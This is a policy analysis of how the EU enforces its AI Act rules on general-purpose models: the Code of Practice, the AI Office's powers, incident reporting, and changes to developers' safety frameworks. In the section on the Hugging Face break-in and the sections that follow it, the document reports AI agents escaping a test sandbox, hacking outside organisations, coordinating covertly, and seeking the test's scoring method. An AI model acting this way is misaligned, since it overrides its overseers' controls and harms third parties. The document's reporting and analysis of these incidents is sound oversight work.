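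Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the company has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or it could not find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. A new frontier model would rarely qualify for the first exception, because it could not score higher than the older model on relevant tests, except for small gains that add no real risk. The second is more open to dispute. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluation is a young field with inconsistent methods, and the Code does not define exactly how much access is "adequate".

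The company may develop the model further or release it only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and repeat the assessment. In principle, this rule could stop a training run in California. But the company writes and applies the criteria itself. It has to justify them to the AI Office, which is a weaker check than needing the office's permission.

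The company must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The full version can come up to 15 business days later if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly submits its reasons for releasing the model. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

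After release, the company has to give some independent researchers free access for further testing. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, if they follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
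|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which benefits companies that are slow to investigate. The rule is still much stricter than anything Australia had in 2026. If OpenAI's agents had seriously breached a French government website, the company would have had to report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, then send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident.

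### What the public can see

Most of this information goes to the AI Office in confidence:

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | On request | Only if the company chooses |
| Copyright policy | Can ask for it | The Code encourages a summary |
| Safety framework | In full | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
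| Model report | In full, apart from national security redactions | Summary, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | Yes, and national authorities where relevant | No duty to publish |

Companies can remove commercially sensitive details from the public summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. National security redactions matter more for foreign influence. They depend on the laws that apply to the company, so US secrecy rules could keep part of an American developer's report from the EU.

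### How the drafts changed

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. One of the experts was Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 forecast about the Brussels effect. The group went through three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, after missing a May target (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* describes the delay).

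The Code became looser in some places during drafting. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained performance indicators for judging whether a company had kept its commitments, and the next draft dropped them. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version had ten. Those counts may overstate the loosening, since the drafters could have merged commitments without removing their content.

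The copyright commitments, by contrast, became stricter. In the third draft, companies had to make only their "best efforts" on several points. The law firm Freshfields found that the final version replaced most of this wording with unqualified commitments, and said it "significantly raises the bar for compliance".

Developers and copyright holders had both lobbied hard. Meta and Google publicly criticised the drafts in early 2025, while copyright holders' organisations complained that the third draft did too little for them. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, in addition to the survey open to other participants. Copyright holders wanted the firmer copyright wording, and dropping the indicators suited developers, but the timing alone does not prove that either group caused the changes.

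### Who signed, and why

If a company signs the Code, the Commission will focus on whether the company follows it, and may count the company's efforts in its favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. In the earlier model, signing lowers the cost of compliance, C. Signing does not give a company immunity, however, and only compliance with formal European standards creates a legal presumption that it has met its duties.

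The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other thirteen are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. No Chinese developer is on the list. The list had 26 names on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), but the large companies in that report have all stayed.

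In July 2025, the signatories gave different reasons for signing. Anthropic said the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported. OpenAI linked signing to its plans to expand in Europe. Google also signed, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, hoped the Code would help Europeans get first-rate AI tools. But he warned that it could slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from existing copyright law.

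Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. The chapter it signed contains the most demanding safety duties, while the copyright chapter restricts the data it can collect, so xAI may have been less willing to give up data than to accept those duties.

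Meta must still show that it meets all the duties under the Act that apply to its models, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission suggests the Code as the benchmark for companies that use other methods, so Meta may have to explain how its practices compare with the Code, which it rejected.

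## How the EU enforces its rules on AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, examine their models, order changes and impose fines, so the AI Office can now act if Meta's explanation does not satisfy it. For models that were already on the EU market before August 2025, these powers start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The delay will protect few leading models because frontier developers replace their models so often.

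### From a request for documents to a fine

Enforcement will usually begin with a request for information. *Article 91* of the law lets the European Commission ask a company for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the company complies. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. The scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

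Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company can object that the Commission is asking for more than it needs. The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, which may give the company a chance to narrow the questions. The company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete.

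The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents leave too much unclear, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal warning from the scientific panel. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model, including its source code. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of the detailed rules also mentioned the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that host it. The final rules, published on EUR-Lex, took effect on 10 August 2026. They require the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access, which gives a company specific terms to dispute.

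The Commission can also order changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request" here too, but a company that refuses risks a fine. There are three kinds of measure, and the conditions differ:

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Comply with Article 53 or 54 (documentation, copyright, EU representative) | Necessary and appropriate |
| Add safeguards against a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level |
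| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate |

The first row does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models, so the Commission has to evaluate a model before it can make the company add safeguards. Evaluation takes time and skilled staff. Oddly, the text sets no such condition for taking a model off the market, although a court would probably want strong evidence before accepting removal as "appropriate".

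A company can avoid an order by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules.

The AI Act (Springlex, 2024) gives model developers the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product inspections. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. The company can then ask the EU courts to annul the measure, which stays in force during the case unless a court suspends it.

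As a last resort, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* of the AI Act allows fines for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order. The same maximum applies to each, so hiding a document can in principle lead to as large a fine as neglecting a safety duty. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

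Before deciding on a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can reply in writing and see the Commission's file, under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It can also appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of several developers. Mätzler found the requests more complicated than their title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article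 55.

The title probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can be fined for answering a simple request with false information, but not for ignoring it. Only a formal decision compels it to reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction, but the Commission seems to follow a similar practice. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company then risks a fine for not responding.

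Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, described the questions to Euractiv that week. The Commission asked how developers protect their models, physically and online, against theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

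Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them. She said the Commission had left out others because it had been in close contact with them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had heard from the Commission. In October, Virkkunen added that the requests had gone to developers around the world (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

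The Commission also wrote about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions on the subject. Publishing the summary is a basic duty that had applied for a year by then, so many companies evidently saw little need to comply before the Commission could fine them.

In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin notes that Virkkunen, speaking in Dublin the same day, mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring without naming any company. The August letters covered the same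 subjects, so Euronews may have been describing those requests rather than new ones.

By late November the Commission had gone further, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur.

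As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, orders or fines under these powers. The requests may already have changed what companies tell the AI Office, but the companies' answers are confidential.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known of these incidents took place in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's powers began. During an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, two models, including its flagship, Sol, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to escape the test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", as Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports.

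Stan writes that the models wanted to cheat on the test. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had been communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test more than to steal the answers.

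Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the break-in. A member of the European Parliament said it was from a company blog post. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the AI Office under the Act, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also mentions a disclosure to the office. Both versions could be true if OpenAI published its account before it notified the office. The politician may also not have known about the notice. Without the date of the notice, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

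OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a chat forum.

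*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the Act required the RubyGems report. Euractiv is more cautious, because the Act does not say precisely how bad an incident must be to count as "serious", and it suggests that OpenAI may interpret the word narrowly. Herbosch, a lawyer and member of the EU's scientific panel, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

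The Code's reporting deadlines all apply only after harm has occurred, such as a death or a serious security breach. Regulators may learn just as much about a model's dangers from an agent that escapes without doing damage, but the developer can plausibly say there is nothing to report.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and he thought it a stretch to treat an escape as "putting a system into service" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

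Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less categorical. He told Soares in an interview that he saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. In his view, applying them is difficult because the Act is product legislation, and its duties depend on a company putting something on the market or into service.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that developers' duties to manage systemic risk, including loss of control, apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading, saying that the Commission will not police the testing phase as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face break-in affected customers in the EU.

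The comparison shows why Europeans would want protection, but not that the Act provides it. An AI system can affect Europe without being offered for sale there. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out against its developer's wishes does not fit that definition well.

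The duties themselves give the Commission a stronger argument. Developers have to notify the Commission about a model during training, and the Code requires them to assess risks before release. These rules would make little sense if the Act didn't apply to a model until it went on sale. The Commission's opponents can reply that those duties prepare for a release, and that a company could test a model it never intends to sell.

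Scannell's argument depends on the models not yet being on the EU market. If Sol was already on sale there, the exemption for testing before release would be much harder to apply to it, even though OpenAI ran this test in private. OpenAI could then rely on the argument only for the other model.

Even if the Commission is right about the law, it cannot use its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, on a model that has never entered the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators look instead at whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their promises under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Regulators could also require limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety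 problems.

A fine avoids this weakness because the Commission calculates the maximum fine from the company's entire turnover, whether or not the model involved earned any of it. But the company would challenge a fine over an internal test, and the Court of Justice would then have to decide what the exemption means.

The answer will affect more than one company. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Anthropic had already reported that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

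### Staff, experts and self-reporting

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole office. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. By any of these counts, the team is far smaller than those of the companies it supervises.

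The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, the two teams would have 110 people in total. Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger AI oversight, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph notes. Outside evaluators are also scarce. Assessing even one model would take a lot of work, because the AI Office would have to match the developer's weeks of testing on a system the office did not build.

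The scientific panel makes up for some of this. It has 60 members, according to the European Commission, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung. The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them. But its members serve in a personal capacity, and most have academic jobs, so they cannot replace full-time inspectors. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. Its members warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

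More staff would not solve that last problem on its own. The AI Office learns about most incidents only if the company tells it, and the company also writes the risk assessments that the office reads. The RubyGems case came to light because outsiders investigated it. The office has since set up a complaints tool and separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on the models. These could help when employees or customers can see a problem, but they are less useful for checking a claim about how much computing power a training run used or what a model scored in a private test.

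In November 2026, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should learn to verify claims about computing power and test results. Uuk, who summarises the letter, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict enforcement.

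### Strict or cooperative enforcement

The letter's signatories also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. A group of researchers and campaigners had made a similar appeal in July, before the powers began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the July appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". Because the AI Office has so few staff, she wanted it to focus on the handful of companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

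Christoph finds some support for early action in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously. Given that precedent, four months without a fine under the AI Act does not suggest weak enforcement. But the Commission has not yet opened any publicly known formal proceedings that could lead to one, and under the Digital Services Act those proceedings prompted the platforms to take the law more seriously.

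The Commission speaks of a "constructive dialogue" with developers, and there is a good case for this approach. A small office depends on companies to explain their models, and companies have a reason to admit less if they expect a fine for every admission. OpenAI reported its worst known incident, and punishing it first, while others stayed silent, could discourage companies from reporting future incidents. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and a court ruled that the testing exemption applied, the Commission would also have much weaker grounds for acting on the next escape. Fines have political consequences too. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law in 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

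But dialogue has so far produced less than its supporters might have hoped. More than 30 companies needed formal letters about a basic copyright duty or the training summary, and the AI Office judged the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the law already gives the AI Office what it needs, but he thinks the office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

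An evaluation would be a reasonable next step, because the Commission could test a company's claims without accusing it of anything. It would also let the Commission order safeguards, which it cannot do based on documents alone. The company could then offer binding commitments in place of an order, for example to keep models off the internet during dangerous tests. OpenAI would have to keep that commitment where it runs its tests, so the change would protect websites outside the EU as much as those inside it.

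## What developers changed because of the EU rules

The AI Office has not yet ordered any developer to change anything, so the EU's effect on these companies has come from the rules themselves and the prospect of enforcement. That effect is hard to isolate because the companies were already following some of the practices in the Code.

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, almost two years before the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that companies announced more than half of these frameworks in 2025. Experts were drafting the Code during the first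 half of that year, but the Seoul promise explains the timing just as well.

US state law may also have caused these changes. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the framework it published. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

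The EU's effect is even harder to isolate because the Code resembles the companies' earlier policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, and collects existing commitments relevant to those measures. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023.

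### How well companies kept voluntary promises

How well AI companies kept earlier voluntary promises gives a baseline for judging the EU rules. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI the highest at 83 per cent and Apple the lowest at 13 per cent.

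Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. They averaged 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some may protect their weights well without disclosing how, since secrecy can help security and they had not promised to publish the details. But outsiders then cannot tell whether those companies kept their word. The AI Act at least lets a regulator ask, and in letters of August 2026 the AI Office asked developers how they protect their models against theft.

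Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what companies had committed to in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from SaferAI, one of the groups that later called for early enforcement of the Act. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

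The researchers also worked out a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The results differ across the study's four dimensions:

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
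| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most avoided firm commitments on major decisions, such as whether to pause development, by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

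Low scores may be natural in such a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents suggest. The scores also do not measure compliance with the Code, because they are based on different criteria. But they indicate where the Code could make a difference. Its signatories commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risk throughout the organisation, and to basing decisions about development and release on whether the risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares these measures with the companies' own policies. Few companies had promised either in any detail.

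### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

The clearest change is at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It stopped evaluating models specifically for their ability to persuade people, although recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracked only three kinds of capability. Three months later, the final Code listed large-scale manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always consider.

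OpenAI brought manipulation back in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) explicitly linked the framework to the Code and to California's law. Because OpenAI had chosen to drop manipulation a year earlier, and California's law does not list it among the catastrophic risks it covers, the EU is the most likely reason for its return.

OpenAI has so far promised little on manipulation. It defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It thinks monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand. The Code calls for measurable tiers for each main risk, so OpenAI seems to fall short. However, the public document is only a summary, and the AI Office may have received more.

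The rest of the document combines California's rules with the EU's. OpenAI takes its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, from California's law. Other parts were written only for the EU. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its most capable models there, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether its report on the most capable models under the AI Act needs an update. It writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code normally requires independent evaluation.

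Google revised its existing framework rather than writing a separate one for regulators. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the AI Act's duties took effect, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) credited Google's own research on how AI manipulates people and did not mention the EU in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Google may well have been planning the addition anyway, but made it just after the Code required signatories to consider this risk.

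Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to the Code in its wording. Under the Code, companies should assign responsibility for risk "across all organizational levels", and Google now writes that it allocates responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". Google also promises an early review if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined", a phrase OpenAI also uses when discussing models under the AI Act. Google could have taken such wording from a template such as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), but METR based that template mainly on the Code.

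Some of these additions lack detail. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, points out that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. Two other changes are more substantial. Google now starts assessing and reducing some risks at a lower level of capability, and it recommends stronger security for models that people could misuse, to protect them against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The Code also requires protection against insiders and outside groups, though the commentary notes that the industry was already increasingly concerned about insider threats. Google has one framework for all its models, so any change the Code prompted applies worldwide.

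Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the company's Frontier Compliance Framework to 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's law took effect. Anthropic said the framework was how it would comply with that law "and other regulatory requirements". It named the EU's Code as one of the rules the framework helps it meet only later, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The timing suggests that California's law was the main reason Anthropic published the framework.

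Anthropic's legal document covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two months later, a new version of its voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations. Those subjects remain among Anthropic's public commitments because both California and the EU require it, so the EU is not solely responsible.

There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out and in the same month that Meta refused to sign it. Meta had promised in Seoul to have a safety framework, and it kept one despite rejecting the Code. xAI's Risk Management Framework dates from 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the Act's duties began. EU influence is more plausible for xAI because it had signed the Code's safety chapter, but it had also made the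 Seoul promise.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, while the Code was in force, Anthropic withdrew one of the industry's best-known safety promises. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new policy no longer commits the company to pause if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place before its models reach the next level of capability. Anthropic also turned some of its promises into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models. It now specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, whereas it used to plan two levels ahead.

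The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports, which it will publish every three to six months. These reports cover public models and some that only its staff use. Williams and Freund think the content of the Risk Reports is broadly in line with what California and the Code require developers to report.

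Anthropic's reason for the change is evidence against a strong EU effect. The company argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards and its competitors did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. A law that binds every developer selling in Europe should ease that concern, because competitors have to meet the same standard. But Anthropic made this argument more than six months after the Act's duties began, and Karnofsky wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic evidently did not expect the EU to hold its competitors to the standard it had set for itself.

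The Code still limits when Anthropic can release a model, because it allows a release only if the company finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Williams and Freund note that under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a Risk Report that finds the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and release its model anyway. That may conflict with the Code. Anthropic could reply that its own model adds little to the total risk. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept that argument, using criteria that Anthropic wrote.

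The Code does not stop companies from dropping promises that go beyond its requirements. It requires companies to define at least one capability tier that their models have not reached, so Anthropic could stop planning two levels ahead and still meet that requirement.

### Who has published what

The duty to summarise training data is the easiest to check, because companies must publish the summary. The AI Office issued a six-page template in July 2025, which covers public and private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five completed summaries as of 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many of these developers had released updated models since the duty began.

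Google described its training data briefly in the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes this as an example of a major developer ignoring the template. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a proper summary as of March 2026.

The number of published summaries then rose quickly. Five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, researchers at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. The researchers grade each summary from A+ to F for transparency (how clear and complete it is) and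 usefulness (how easily people such as copyright holders can find and understand it).

| Company | Position on the Code | Summaries found | Apparently missing | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Signed | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Google | Signed | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Refused | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| xAI | Signed safety chapter only | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |

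The timing is good evidence that the EU caused this change, because the large developers mostly ignored the duty until fines were close. A California law has also required a summary of training data since January 2026. If that law had been the main cause, the EU summaries should have appeared around the same time, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes how xAI sued California, arguing that the state's law forces it to reveal trade secrets. xAI has still published EU summaries for two of its models.

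Companies had kept about half of their promises to the White House, as far as outsiders could tell, without any threat of punishment. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comply at all with the EU disclosure duty in its first seven months. A legal duty that nobody enforced thus achieved less than voluntary promises, at least for a disclosure that could expose companies to copyright claims.

Signing the Code seems to make no difference to whether a company meets this duty. Meta and xAI have no known missing summaries, while Google, which signed the whole Code, has fourteen. The duty comes from the Act itself, so it binds companies that rejected the Code's copyright chapter. Google also releases many models, so it has more summaries to write. Anthropic's six missing summaries are all for Claude versions 4.6 and earlier. Every later version on the list has one, so the company may now publish them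 routinely. OpenAI's missing summaries include the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time of the Hugging Face break-in.

None of the five companies scored above C+ on either measure. Small developers such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative got the best grades, so the template does not prevent a good summary. The large developers risk more by giving details, because a copyright holder could use them in court.

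Outsiders cannot compare the five companies in the same way on copyright policies or serious-incident reports, because companies do not have to publish either.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company decides which incidents to report, a question that the RubyGems case raised. Staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident, which OpenAI defines broadly, and then check whether it meets the legal criteria for a report. OpenAI can therefore classify an event internally as a safety incident and still conclude that the law does not require a report.

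Google's public framework is vaguer about notifying governments. The company "aims" to share information with them if a model has reached a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Like OpenAI, Google may have promised the AI Office more in confidence.

### How far the changes reach

Most of the changes that the EU clearly caused are at the information level, the lowest of the three levels of influence. The changes at the global level are mostly promises in company documents, and their causes are less certain.

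| Change | Level | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of training data | Information | The EU's power to impose fines |
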